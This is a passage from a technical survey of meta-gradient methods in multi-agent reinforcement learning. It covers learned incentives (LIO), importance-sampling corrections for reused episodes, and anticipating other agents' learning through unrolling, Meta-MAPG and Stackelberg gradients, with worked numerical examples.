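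The drawback is that the reward network is no longer designed only to improve the team return. If two agents should do the same thing, LIIR can reward them equally, while CoDiCon has to rank one above the other. Mai and colleagues report that CoDiCon outperformed existing methods in StarCraft II and a football simulation, with LIIR among the baselines. But CoDiCon also uses MAPPO, a strong multi-agent actor-critic algorithm, so the comparison with LIIR doesn't isolate the effect of the ranking.

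### Paying other agents to learn

All these methods rely on a team return that every reward network can be trained to increase. When asked about competitive games, Du and colleagues suggested using a global score and designing an intrinsic reward for each competitor, but they left this to future work. When agents have separate interests, one agent could instead use rewards to influence what another learns.

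In Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), a 2020 method, each agent has an ordinary policy and a separate incentive function, which sets the reward given to each of the other agents for their actions. The recipients add these rewards to their environment rewards and learn from the total. Each agent then improves its incentive function by differentiating through the recipients' updates.

With two agents, let $\omega$ be the parameters of agent 1's incentive function and $m_\omega$ the payment that it makes to agent 2. Agent 2 takes an ordinary step on its own reward plus the payment:

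$$\theta^{2\prime}=\theta^2+\alpha\,\nabla_2\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(r^2_t+m_\omega(o^1_t,a^2_t)\big)\Big].$$

Agent 1 then adjusts $\omega$ to raise its own environment return after that step, less a charge for the payments:

$$\Big(\frac{\partial\theta^{2\prime}}{\partial\omega}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_{\theta^{2\prime}}V^1\;-\;c\,\nabla_\omega(\text{expected payments}),$$

where $c$ sets how heavily the payments count. With more agents, the first term is summed over all the recipients.

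LIO is strategically close to LOLA, since a self-interested agent differentiates through another agent's learning, but its calculation is closer to LIIR's. The incentive is a reward, so it enters the recipient's update only as a multiplier of the recipient's score, and $\partial\theta^{2\prime}/\partial\omega$ is again a score times the gradient of a reward. LIO therefore avoids the product of two agents' scores that makes LOLA's shaping term so noisy.

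LOLA does no better than naive learning in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but a reward from one agent to another can make cooperation worthwhile. Without such a reward, cooperating lowers agent 2's return by 1. If agent 1 gives agent 2 $m$ of its own points for cooperating, the slope of agent 2's return with respect to $q$, its probability of cooperating, becomes $m-1$, so agent 2 gains from cooperating when $m$ is above 1. Agent 2's cooperation adds 2 to agent 1's return, so both agents are better off when $m$ is between 1 and 2.

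That payment is hard to find by meta-gradient, because agent 1 counts the whole payment but only one step of the learning it causes. Agent 2's next step is $q'=q+\alpha(m-1)$. Raising $m$ by one unit raises $q'$ by $\alpha$ and agent 1's return by $2\alpha$, while the charge for payments rises by $cq$. Agent 1 therefore increases its offer only while $q$ is below $2\alpha/c$. With $\alpha=0.1$ and payments charged in full ($c=1$), the offer starts to fall once agent 2 cooperates more than 20% of the time. To sustain cooperation, $c$ has to be small, much as LOLA needs a large enough anticipated step.

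The penalty for giving incentives applies only to the incentive function. "Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents", the paper that introduced LIO, argues that the policy shouldn't be penalised for incentives it doesn't produce. Each agent's policy remains a naive learner that maximises its environment reward plus the incentives it receives, and only the incentive function takes other agents' learning into account.

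One could instead make giving reward to another agent an ordinary action and let the agent learn when to use it. But an ordinary policy gradient measures returns while the other agents' policies stay fixed. If the gift only changes what the recipient learns for later episodes, the gradient counts the giver's loss but not the later benefit. The LIO paper uses such agents as baselines, along with LOLA and agents penalized for unequal rewards.

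LIO's simplest test beyond the prisoner's dilemma was a game called Escape Room. An agent earns 10 points for leaving through a door, but the door opens only if enough other agents pull a lever, and an agent loses 1 point for any other movement. With two agents, one of them at the lever, the best joint score is 9, but the agent at the lever scores −1 unless the other rewards it. LIO agents learned to split the roles and came close to this joint score. Across the harder games, they did considerably better than standard learners and LOLA.

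This success depends on one agent being able to reward another directly, which LOLA agents couldn't do in the original experiments. LIO requires recipients to include these rewards in the total they learn from. A team of cooperating developers could arrange that, and so could a platform that enforces the transfers, but a rival could leave the rewards out of its training. Agent 1 also needs the recipient's policy parameters, learning rule and step size, or a good model of them, as it would with LOLA.

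### A planner instead of a peer

When every agent both acts and pays, each one's incentives can interfere with the others'. A 2021 extension, adaptive incentive design, gives the incentive function to a central planner that takes no part in the game. The agents learn from their own rewards plus whatever the planner adds or takes away, and the planner tries to raise social welfare, $W$, a measure of how well the population does as a whole. Its meta-gradient adds up the effects through all the agents' learning steps:

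$$\sum_j\Big(\frac{\partial\theta_j'}{\partial\omega}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_{\theta_j'}W.$$

The planner evaluates its incentives on new episodes, played after the agents have updated, because an incentive cannot affect behaviour in episodes already played. In small test games, the planner led selfish agents to nearly optimal cooperation and did much better than planners that ignored the agents' learning. In a simulated economy, where the incentives were taxes, it found a better trade-off between productivity and equality than the baselines.

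Formally, a planner whose welfare measure is the team return closely resembles a centralised LIIR. In practice, LIIR's designer owns the agents and can choose how they learn, whereas the planner has to influence agents that pursue their own rewards. Like LIIR and LIO, the planner accounts for a single learning step, while other bilevel methods try to account for the agents' full response.

The three main constructions differ as follows:

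| | LOLA | LIIR | LIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whose update?** | The opponent's | The agent's own | The recipient's |
| **With respect to what?** | The learner's own policy | The agent's intrinsic reward function | The payer's incentive function |
| **For whose return?** | The learner's | The team's | The payer's, less a charge for payments |
| **What goes into the mixed second derivative?** | The opponent's reward and both agents' scores | The agent's score and the gradient of its intrinsic reward | The recipient's score and the gradient of the payment |

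## When can samples from the old policy stand in for samples from the updated one?

A meta-gradient is based on the return after a learning step, which in LIRPG and LIIR is the return at the updated parameters $\theta'$. But when the learner has just calculated $\theta'$, all its episodes come from the old parameters $\theta$. It can either collect new episodes with the updated policy or reweight the old ones. Full reweighting can be exact on average, but it quickly becomes too noisy to use, so practical methods keep only part of the correction.

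### Reweighting old data

Suppose samples $x$ come from a distribution $q$, but the average of $f(x)$ under another distribution $p$ is what matters. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[f(x)]=\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\Big[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x)\Big].$$

Importance sampling lets samples from the old policy $q$ stand in for samples from the updated policy $p$, as long as $q$ gives some probability to everything that $p$ can produce. The AI company Thinking Machines documents the same correction for cases where the policy that generated the data differs from the one being trained.

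For a whole episode, the ratio is simple because the environment's probabilities appear in both numerator and denominator and cancel. Only the action probabilities remain. Let $\rho_t=\pi_{\theta'}(a_t\mid s_t)/\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ be the importance ratio at step $t$. A reward can't depend on later actions, so it needs only the ratios up to its own step:

$$J(\theta')=\mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\rho_0\rho_1\cdots\rho_t\,r_t\Big].$$

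Differentiating the ratios gives the gradient at the new parameters, still from old data:

$$\nabla_{\theta'}J(\theta')=\mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\rho_0\cdots\rho_t\,r_t\sum_{k\le t}\nabla_{\theta'}\log\pi_{\theta'}(a_k\mid s_k)\Big].$$

At $\theta'=\theta$, all the ratios equal 1 and this is the ordinary policy gradient. *On a Connection between Importance Sampling and the Likelihood Ratio Policy Gradient* (Tang and Abbeel, 2010) derives the policy gradient this way and concludes that standard methods under-use past experience. Those methods use only the current policy's episodes and estimate only the gradient of the return at the current parameters, whereas the identity can use episodes from any earlier policy to estimate the return itself at other parameters.

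### What LIRPG corrects

To avoid playing a second episode with the updated policy, Zheng and colleagues use

$$\nabla_{\theta'}J\approx G_t\,\frac{\nabla_{\theta'}\pi_{\theta'}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}=G_t\,\rho_t\,\nabla_{\theta'}\log\pi_{\theta'}(a_t\mid s_t),$$

where $G_t$ is here the extrinsic return from step $t$ onward. The formula contains one ratio, for the action at step $t$. It omits the ratios of earlier actions, which would account for the new policy reaching different states. It also omits those of later actions, although $G_t$ depends on what the old policy did next.

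For example, suppose an episode has two decisions, and the agent earns 1 point only if it gets both right. If it gets each one right with probability $p$, its return is $p^2$ and the slope of the return is $2p$. An update that raises $p$ from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the slope by 20%, from 1 to 1.2.

In the old data, a quarter of the episodes succeed. With all the ratios, each success has weight $1.2\times1.2=1.44$ and a score of $2/0.6$, so the estimate is $0.25\times1.44\times2/0.6=1.2$, which is correct. LIRPG's formula uses a single ratio for each decision, so each of the two right decisions in a successful episode contributes $1/0.5=2$. The estimate is then $0.25\times4=1$, which is still the slope at the old parameters. The true slope rises because each decision becomes more valuable when the agent is more likely to get the other one right, but a single ratio leaves the other decision's probability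 at its old value.

For one small update, this hardly matters. In the numerical LIIR example, the probability of attacking rose from 0.5 to 0.500125, a ratio of 1.00025. With a change that small, the old and new gradients are nearly the same, with or without a correction.

The gap can be larger when a learner makes many updates on the same data. For their simulated robots, Zheng and colleagues used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a policy-gradient method that makes several passes over each batch. Each batch held 2,048 steps of experience, and ten passes in groups of 32 gave 640 updates before any new data arrived. By the last update, the policy could be far from the one that collected the data. The denominator of the ratio must therefore be the action's probability when the agent took it, not after the previous update.

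The critic can also be out of date. LIRPG trains a separate value network to predict extrinsic return, using the rewards that earlier policies earned. An outdated prediction doesn't bias the gradient when it is used only as a baseline. But on Atari each copy of the agent plays only five steps between updates, so the critic's prediction also stands in for the return after those steps. An importance ratio on the current action doesn't correct for how much better or worse the new policy would do from that point on.

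### Whose ratio in a team?

LIIR can reuse its episodes in the same way. The direct counterpart of LIRPG's formula for agent $i$ is

$$\nabla_{\theta_i'}J^{\text{team}}\approx A^{\text{team}}\,\frac{\nabla_{\theta_i'}\pi_{\theta_i'}(a_i\mid o_i)}{\pi_{\theta_i}(a_i\mid o_i)}.$$

This adjusts only for the change in agent $i$'s own action probabilities. The whole team updates in the same round, but the formula evaluates agent $i$'s new policy alongside its teammates' old ones.

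Suppose two agents earn a point if exactly one of them attacks. If they attack with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the slope of the team return with respect to $p_1$ is $1-2p_2$. Both probabilities start at 0.5, and after a noisy batch both move to 0.6. The agents now attack together too often, and the true slope is $-0.2$. If agent 1 reweights the old samples using only its own policy ratio, they still reflect agent 2's old probability, so the estimated slope is $1-2\times0.5=0$. As in the earlier overshooting problem, agent 1's reward network then gets no signal to discourage attacks.

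The full correction multiplies the importance ratios of all the agents. This treats the team as a single agent whose action is the list of everyone's actions, an idea that K-level policy gradients also use. The need for all the ratios is hard to avoid in the original LIIR experiments, because updating the shared network changes every agent's policy at once.

### How quickly the noise grows

Multiplying more ratios removes bias but adds noise. Take an agent with two actions, whose old policy chose each half the time and whose new policy chooses them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The ratios are 1.2 and 0.8. They average 1 in the old data, as they must, and their squares average $(1.44+0.64)/2=1.04$. If the agent makes the same choice repeatedly, the mean squares multiply:

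| Decisions | Mean squared ratio, new policy 0.6/0.4 | Equivalent fresh episodes per 1,000 old ones | Mean squared ratio, new policy 0.55/0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 | 962 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 1.48 | 676 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 50.5 | 20 | 2.70 |

The third column divides 1,000 by the mean squared ratio, a common rule of thumb for how many fresh episodes would give similar precision. For episodes of 100 decisions, a modest change in policy reduces this number by 98%, to about 20.

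The reason is that episodes typical of the old policy are atypical of the new one. An old episode with 50 choices of each action gets a weight of only 0.13. The new policy would usually choose the first action about 60 times, and fewer than 3% of the old episodes reach that number. On average these episodes carry more than half of the total weight, so the estimate depends on how many of them happen to be in the batch.

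The factors multiply across agents as well as time steps. Ten agents that each make ten decisions produce the same mean square, 50.5, as one agent that makes 100. In LIIR's 8M map, the learning side has eight marines, so if each marine's policy changed this much, the mean square of the joint ratio would pass 50 within 13 steps. Correcting for the entire team can therefore be impractical even in short battles.

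### What the usual remedies give up

The simplest remedy is a smaller step. Halving the change in policy, to 0.55/0.45, cuts the mean square over 100 decisions from 50.5 to 2.7. Smaller steps slow learning, but a learner that collects new data after every update may already be taking steps this small.

Another way to reduce variance is to weight each reward only by the ratios for decisions made before it, as the identity above already does. *Importance Sampling Techniques for Policy Optimization* describes this per-decision method as introducing no bias. If the agent in the example receives a reward after each of its 100 decisions, the mean squared weight on a reward averages about 13 instead of 50. The last reward's weight still includes all 100 ratios, so the method helps most with early rewards. LIRPG cuts much further by using a single ratio, which does introduce bias. *Importance Sampling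 Techniques for Policy Optimization* also combines episodes from several past policies, which provides more data for the same amount of play.

PPO limits the ratio itself. verl, an open-source library for reinforcement learning, gives its objective as the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_tA_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big),$$

with $\epsilon$ typically 0.2. The clip function replaces a ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and one above 1.2 with 1.2. Once a good action has become more than 1.2 times as likely, making it likelier still no longer improves the objective, and the same applies to making a bad action less than 0.8 times as likely.

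Clipping the ratios introduces a bias that more data won't remove. Suppose one action has an advantage of 1 and the other an advantage of 0, and the new policy chooses the better one with probability 0.7 instead of 0.5. The better action's ratio is 1.4, so the unclipped average is $0.5\times1.4=0.7$. Clipping the ratio at 1.2 reduces this to 0.6. Clipping each ratio also does little to limit long products, since 100 ratios of 1.2 multiply to about 83 million.

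Clipping can make ordinary policy learning steadier, but in a learned-reward method it can also leave the reward network with less to learn from. If the inner update clips an action, the action contributes nothing to the policy's gradient. Small changes in its intrinsic reward then don't alter the learning step, and the reward network learns nothing from it through $\partial\theta'/\partial\eta$. An action clipped in the outer objective drops out of $\nabla_{\theta'}J$.

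V-trace, developed for systems in which many workers generate episodes with slightly outdated copies of the policy, caps the ratios it uses to train a critic. The caps keep the products of these ratios from growing too large, but the critic then learns the value of a policy somewhere between the old and the new. With a cap of 1 and the policies from the table, it evaluates a policy that chooses the two actions with probabilities of about 0.56 and 0.44 instead of 0.6 and 0.4. According to the survey *Meta-Policy Gradients*, a later method called STAC also learns the degree of truncation by meta-gradient.

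In *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zawalski, Osiński and colleagues (2021) extend V-trace to several agents as MA-Trace. They prove a fixed-point theorem that guarantees convergence, and find in experiments on StarCraft battles that importance sampling is a key factor in performance. This is useful evidence that correcting slightly outdated data helps with several learners. They don't test a meta-gradient, where the outer objective needs the slope of the return at $\theta'$ as well as an accurate critic.

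That distinction also matters for trust regions, which limit how far the new policy may move from the old one, usually by capping the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ). Within a small enough region, single-action ratios give a good estimate of the new policy's return. In the example with two decisions, the estimated return at $p=0.6$ is 0.35, close to the true value of 0.36. But the estimated slope there is 1 instead of 1.2, an error of 17%. The error in the return shrinks with the square of the step size, while the error in the slope shrinks only in proportion to the step size. A trust region tight enough for ordinary policy improvement may therefore still be too loose for a meta-gradient.

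### Using new episodes instead

The importance-sampling identity also assumes that $\theta'$ is fixed before sampling, but LIRPG calculates $\theta'$ from the same episode that it then uses to evaluate $\theta'$. An action that happened to go well therefore influences both the learning step and the estimate of how good that step is, and the ratios can't correct for this.

Suppose an agent chooses equally often between action A, with extrinsic reward 1, and action B, with extrinsic reward 3. Its intrinsic reward is $\eta$ for A and zero for B. Raising $\eta$ pushes the agent towards the worse action, so the meta-gradient should be negative. With log-odds as the policy parameter and a very small step, it is $-\alpha\lambda/8$. This is the product of an inner factor, the effect of $\eta$ on the policy parameter, and an outer factor, the effect of that parameter on expected extrinsic reward.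 Suppose both factors are estimated from the same single sample. If the sample is B, the estimate is zero. If it is A, the inner factor is $\alpha\lambda/2$ and the outer factor is half of A's extrinsic reward, so the estimate is $\alpha\lambda/4$. The average estimate is therefore $+\alpha\lambda/8$, which has the wrong sign.

Subtracting a baseline of 2, the average payoff, changes A's contribution to $-\alpha\lambda/4$ and the average to the correct $-\alpha\lambda/8$. In ordinary policy gradients a baseline only reduces noise, but here it also removes a bias. Larger batches also reduce the bias, because most products then combine an inner factor from one sample with an outer factor from another.

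New episodes avoid both problems. In the general scheme that *Meta-Policy Gradients* describes, the learner updates its policy on one episode, plays another with the updated policy, and uses the second to evaluate the update. The second episode comes from the current policy, so the learner can reuse it for the next policy update. After the first round, each update therefore needs only one new episode, the same as in LIRPG. The learner just has to wait for the next episode before it adjusts the reward, and keep the derivatives of the last policy update in memory until then.

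This weakens LIRPG's reason for reusing episodes. Only LIRPG and one other of the six meta-gradient methods that the survey lists for tuning parts of a learning algorithm use importance sampling in the outer objective. New episodes are the better default for an agent that will keep playing anyway. Reuse makes more sense when new episodes are hard to collect, or when the goal is to take many steps on each batch.

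Reuse could also remove LOLA-DiCE's need for a simulator. Agent 1 could reweight the first batch of episodes by the predicted ratio for each of agent 2's actions instead of simulating a second batch. Those ratios depend on agent 1's parameters through agent 2's anticipated step, so agent 1 could still use the chain rule to differentiate through that step. But if agent 1 anticipated a large step over a long game, its estimates would have the noise shown in the table.

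### Ratios that equal one

DiCE multiplies each reward by a "magic box" that always has the value 1. Read as importance sampling, this construction is less mysterious. For one old episode, consider

$$\hat J(\theta')=\sum_t\gamma^t\,\rho_0(\theta')\cdots\rho_t(\theta')\,r_t$$

as a function of $\theta'$. Its average is the true return $J(\theta')$ for every $\theta'$ that the old policy covers. Two functions that agree throughout a region have the same derivatives there, so differentiating $\hat J$ any number of times gives an estimate that is correct on average. DiCE is this function at the point $\theta'=\theta$, where the frozen copy of the policy supplies the denominators and all the ratios equal 1.

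At that point every ratio is 1, so no weight can explode, but the derivatives are still noisy. The first derivative of a product of ratios is a sum of scores, and the second contains products of scores from every pair of steps. Clipping doesn't help, because a limit of 1.2 never applies to a ratio of 1. Reducing the noise requires removing some of these products or subtracting something correlated with them.

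Off-policy evaluation means estimating a policy's return from another policy's data, and there are many estimators for it. *Unifying Gradient Estimators for Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Off-Policy Evaluation* (Tang, Kozuno and colleagues, 2021) showed that differentiating such an estimator gives an estimator of higher derivatives. Several methods that were first derived separately can be obtained this way. Differentiating per-decision importance sampling gives DiCE, and differentiating a doubly robust estimator, which uses a critic to cancel some of the noise, gives Loaded DiCE.

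The low-variance curvature estimator adds up the effects of changing one action at a time. Its first derivative is correct at $\theta'=\theta$, but its second derivative leaves out products of terms from different steps. In the example with two decisions, its estimate near $p=0.5$ is the straight line $0.25+(p'-0.5)$, although the second derivative of $p^2$ is 2. Adding the joint effect of changing both actions contributes $(p'-0.5)^2$ and restores the correct curve. In longer episodes, including the joint effect for every pair of steps gives correct second derivatives but still leaves errors in the third and higher derivatives.

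LOLA needs those pairs to learn reciprocity, but with a single inner step, LIRPG and LIIR need only a first derivative of the extrinsic return. Single-action ratios are adequate for them while $\theta'$ stays close to $\theta$.

A 2022 follow-up by Tang, *Biased Gradient Estimate with Drastic Variance Reduction for Meta Reinforcement Learning*, concerns the samples used for the inner update. An unbiased meta-gradient must include the outer parameters' effect on which episodes the inner learner sees, and the ratio is a product over all $N$ episodes in the inner batch. Tang found that the variance of the unbiased estimate grows in proportion to $N$, so collecting more inner data makes the estimate noisier. Omitting the effect gives a simpler estimate whose bias and variance both shrink as $N$ grows, and most practical algorithms already use some version of it.

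## How many of the other agent's learning steps should be followed?

LOLA anticipates one learning step, which can leave most of the available gain unclaimed. In the earlier example with two numbers, agent 1 earns $y-\tfrac12x^2$, and agent 2 is a naive learner that moves $y$ towards $x$. With a step size of 0.1, each step closes a tenth of the gap, so $k$ steps against a fixed $x$ take $y$ to

$$y_k=(1-0.9^k)\,x+0.9^k\,y.$$

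If agent 1 evaluates its return at $y_k$, its gradient is $1-0.9^k-x$, and it settles at $x=1-0.9^k$:

| Steps followed | Final $x$ and $y$ | $V^1$ | $V^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.095 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.326 | 0.084 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.439 | 0.212 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.493 | 0.386 |
| All | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

By following ten of agent 2's learning steps, agent 1 already gets 88% of what it can get. But this is an easy case, because agent 1 has a perfect model of agent 2 and can calculate everything exactly.

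### Differentiating through a chain of steps

The direct way to follow several steps is unrolling. Agent 1 simulates the opponent's updates one after another, keeps them all in the computation graph, and differentiates its final return back through the whole chain. LOLA-DiCE does this when it uses more than one inner step, as pseudocode from Zhao and colleagues shows. Each inner step needs its own batch of simulated episodes, and the software has to store the opponent's parameters at every step. Prakash and colleagues list this memory use and instability as drawbacks of unrolling. Sampling bias also grows with the number of inner steps.

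The instability arises because each later step multiplies the effect of earlier ones by the Hessian factor, $I+\eta H$. In the example, $H=-1$, so the factor is 0.9 and old effects fade. Where agent 2's return curves upwards just as strongly, as it can near a saddle point, $H=1$ and the factor is 1.1, so a hundred further steps multiply the effect by nearly 14,000. The derivative is still correct, but it is useless because it holds only for tiny changes in agent 1's policy.

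A wrong step size can cause the same problem. Suppose agent 1 uses a step size of 2.5 to predict agent 2's updates. The predicted $y$ then overshoots $x$ by more at each step, and if agent 1 follows ten steps, it moves toward $x=-57$.

### When both agents keep updating

Plain unrolling also holds agent 1's policy fixed while agent 2 takes its $k$ steps, although agent 1 will be learning too. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, drop that assumption. Their method, Meta-MAPG, looks for starting parameters $\theta^1_0$ that will serve agent 1 well over a whole chain of updates by both agents. If $\xi_m$ is the batch of episodes after $m$ updates, the gradient of agent 1's return after $\ell$ updates is

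$$\mathbb{E}\Big[R^1(\xi_\ell)\Big(\underbrace{\nabla\log\pi(\xi_0\mid\theta^1_0)}_{\text{current policy}}+\underbrace{\sum_{m=1}^{\ell}\nabla\log\pi(\xi_m\mid\theta^1_m)}_{\text{own learning}}+\underbrace{\sum_{m=1}^{\ell}\nabla\log\pi(\xi_m\mid\theta^2_m)}_{\text{peer learning}}\Big)\Big],$$

with every gradient taken with respect to $\theta^1_0$. The current-policy term covers the effect of agent 1's first actions on the episodes that both agents learn from. The own-learning term covers the effect of the starting point on agent 1's later policies, and the peer-learning term its effect on agent 2's. The peer-learning term plays the role of LOLA's shaping term. An older method, Meta-PG, has the other two but treats the peer's learning as beyond agent 1's influence.

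In a zero-sum game, that omission can lower an agent's score. Suppose agent 1 earns $\theta^1\theta^2$, agent 2 earns the negative of that, and each takes one naive step before the game is scored. Agent 2 starts at 1, and both step sizes are 0.1. If agent 1 starts at $a$, agent 2 moves to $1-0.1a$, so a larger $a$ lowers agent 2's parameter more. The best choice is $a=4.95$, which earns 2.55. Meta-PG ignores the effect of $a$ on agent 2's step and keeps raising $a$ to 10, where agent 2's parameter reaches zero and agent 1 earns nothing. Agent 1 would have earned 0.1 by starting at zero. Kim and colleagues report the same kind of failure in their version of this game, where training with Meta-PG made performance worse.

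The main Meta-MAPG experiments train agent 1 in advance against a population of partners, and then pair it with a new partner. From then on, both agents take ordinary policy-gradient steps, so agent 1 can anticipate its partner's learning only through its starting parameters. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the total reward over the chain was 13.77 for Meta-MAPG and 6.13 for Meta-PG. With partners unlike those in training, the gap narrowed, with totals of 11.12 and 7.60. Agents trained with the other methods started by defecting, and their partners soon defected too. The Meta-MAPG agent started by cooperating and exploited its partner later, which benefits agent 1 but is unlikely to sustain mutual cooperation.

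In rock-paper-scissors, it learned to lose slightly in the first two batches and win more in the later ones. It still outperformed Meta-PG with three and four players, although every method did worse as the number of players grew.

Kim and colleagues also found that Meta-MAPG beat both LOLA-DiCE and a plain policy gradient. In the fairest test, they removed a single term and kept the training the same. Without the peer-learning term, agent 1 failed to exploit its partner's updates, and without the own-learning term, it failed to adjust its own policy to them, so both terms matter in this game. Meta-MAPG's advantage shrank when agent 1 had to infer its partner's parameters from behaviour, but it still beat Meta-PG.

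The peer term made little difference in a cooperative task where two agents each controlled one leg of a simulated running robot. Meta-MAPG and Meta-PG did about equally well. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the shared reward, which already leads the teammate to change its policy in ways that benefit agent 1.

### The complete response

At the other extreme, agent 1 can assume that agent 2 will learn until it has nothing left to gain. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then plays its best response. The leader doesn't have to simulate the follower's learning to differentiate through the result. At a best response, agent 2's gradient $\nabla_2V^2$ is zero, and it has to stay zero when $\theta^1$ changes slightly. The implicit function theorem turns this condition into a derivative of the best response, and the leader's gradient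 becomes

$$\nabla_1V^1-(\nabla_1\nabla_2V^2)\,(\nabla_2^2V^2)^{-1}\,\nabla_2V^1.$$

This gradient is the naive gradient plus LOLA's shaping term, with $-(\nabla_2^2V^2)^{-1}$ in place of the step size $\eta$. In the two-number example, agent 2's Hessian is −1, so the gradient is $1-x$ and the leader goes to $x=1$. Unrolling approaches the same answer because the sum $0.1\times(1+0.9+0.81+\dots)$ converges to 1.

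The formula requires a smooth $V^2$, a follower whose gradient is exactly zero, and an invertible Hessian. If the Hessian is also negative definite, the point is a local maximum for the follower. Neural networks often have nearly flat directions, in which the Hessian is close to zero and its inverse is very large.

### Inverting a large Hessian

Much of the work on this problem concerns a single agent, with its actor as leader and its critic as follower. *Stackelberg Actor-Critic* (Zheng, Fiez and colleagues, 2021) gave the actor the gradient above, with the critic's prediction error as the follower's objective. (This is a different Zheng from the one behind LIRPG.) In a toy problem, ordinary actor and critic updates circled the solution before reaching it, while the Stackelberg updates went almost straight there. On standard control tasks, the version with the actor as leader always did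 at least as well as the ordinary algorithm. It did best when the critic took several steps for each step of the actor, presumably because the critic was then closer to the best response that the actor's gradient assumes.

Zheng and colleagues add a constant $\lambda$ to the Hessian's diagonal before inverting it, to stabilize the inverse. At $\lambda=0$ the leader anticipates the complete response, and as $\lambda$ grows its update approaches the naive gradient. In the two-number example, this damping gives $x=1/(1+\lambda)$, so at $\lambda=9$ the leader reaches 0.1, the same value it reaches with one LOLA step.

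The damping $\lambda$ is usually large in practice. According to Prakash and colleagues, the Stackelberg actor-critic used $\lambda=500$ for continuous control. In any direction where the critic's curvature is well below 500, the damped inverse is close to 1/500, so the "complete response" is about the same as one gradient step of size 0.002.

Prakash and colleagues manage with 50. They attribute earlier failures to conjugate gradient, an iterative method for solving linear equations that can fail badly when a matrix is nearly singular. Their algorithm, BLPO, instead uses the Nyström method, which approximates the Hessian from a few sampled columns. BLPO then has to invert only a small matrix, with one row and column for each sampled column. In directions that the sample misses, the leader again anticipates roughly a single small step, here of size 1/50.

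In tests on eight control tasks, with 15 runs each, BLPO learned clearly better policies than PPO on two simulated walking and hopping robots, learned faster on two pendulum tasks, and roughly matched PPO on the rest. BLPO took longer to run than PPO, especially on simple tasks, where the simulator uses little of the computing time. The conjugate-gradient version was even slower and never did better. The convergence proof requires a critic that is linear in its parameters, but the experiments used neural networks that were not.

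These results are encouraging for computing the derivative, but they provide little evidence about anticipating opponents. A critic is an unusually convenient follower because the designer knows its objective, parameters and learning rule, and the critic has no interests of its own.

### When the best response jumps

The formula fails in the prisoner's dilemma. In the simplified repeated game, agent 2's return is linear in $q$, its probability of cooperating, with slope $-1+2\gamma(p_C-p_D)$, so the Hessian is zero. Agent 2's best response is never to cooperate when the gap $p_C-p_D$ is below 0.52 and always to cooperate when it is above. A leader that anticipates the complete response therefore gets no gradient towards reciprocity on either side of that threshold, whereas LOLA gets a shaping term everywhere.

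A common remedy is to give the follower a bonus for randomness, equal to $\tau$ times the entropy of its policy. The log-odds of cooperating under its best response are then $(-1+2\gamma(p_C-p_D))/\tau$, which changes smoothly. When the gap $p_C-p_D$ is zero and $\tau=1$, agent 2's probability of cooperating, $q$, is 0.27 and increases with the gap at a rate of 0.38. With $\tau=0.1$, the rate falls below 0.001. A large bonus gives the leader a usable gradient, but it describes an opponent that cooperates about a quarter of the time even when defecting would give it a higher return.

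*Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via the Development of Hyper-gradient without Lower-Level Convexity* (Yang, Gao and Yuan, 2024) shows that the entropy bonus also removes the Hessian from the calculation. Its leader sets the follower's reward, as in LIO, and its problems have finitely many states and actions. The follower's optimal values then solve a fixed-point equation, and differentiating it requires only first derivatives. The calculation does involve inverting the matrix $I-\gamma P$, where $P$ holds the probabilities of moving between states under the optimal policy, but this matrix is always invertible when $\gamma$ is below 1.

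*A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) avoids the inverse by training two copies of the follower. The first maximises its own return, and the second also gives a small weight $w$ to the leader's objective. The leader uses the difference between them to work out how to change the follower's reward. In the two-number example, the first follower chooses $y=x$ and the second chooses $y=x+w$. The slope of $V^2$ with respect to $x$ is $y$, so it differs by $w$ between the two. Dividing this difference by $w$ gives 1, the same correction as the inverse Hessian.

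Their algorithm updates the leader, both followers and their critics together, and gradually reduces the entropy bonus so that the solution approaches the original problem's. Reducing the bonus slows the guaranteed convergence. Under their bounds, halving the target for the squared gradient takes about 1,000 times as many samples, compared with eight times if the bonus stays fixed. The proof also assumes that the follower's Hessian, which the algorithm never computes, is invertible everywhere. Taken literally, this assumption cannot hold for the softmax policies in the theorem, because adding the same number to all the action scores in a state leaves the policy unchanged.

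Zeng and colleagues' method beat the alternatives at placing a goal in a small grid and at training a small language model to write cheerful tweets. In the grid, an alternative that updated the leader without considering the follower's response got stuck at a worse solution. The researchers set the entropy bonus to zero for the tweets, so that result doesn't test reducing the bonus gradually.

### Learning the response directly

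Another approach is to train a model of the response. *Bi-level Actor-Critic for Multi-agent Coordination* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2019) does this with two real agents. The follower's policy takes the leader's action as an input, and the leader picks the action with the highest value given the follower's response. The leader needs no Hessian because the follower responds to an action rather than to policy parameters.

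In one of their test games, the leader chooses A, B or C and the follower chooses X, Y or Z. Only four pairs of actions earn either agent anything:

| Pair of actions | Leader earns | Follower earns |
|---|---|---|
| A-X | 20 | 15 |
| B-X | 30 | 0 |
| B-Y | 10 | 5 |
| C-Z | 5 | 10 |

If the leader commits to A, the follower's best response is X, and both do better than at either of the pure-strategy Nash equilibria, B-Y and C-Z. Bi-level actor-critic reached A-X in all 100 runs, and none of the five other methods did. But once the follower has settled on X, the leader would earn more by switching to B, so A-X lasts only because the designers trained both agents together and built in the leader's commitment.

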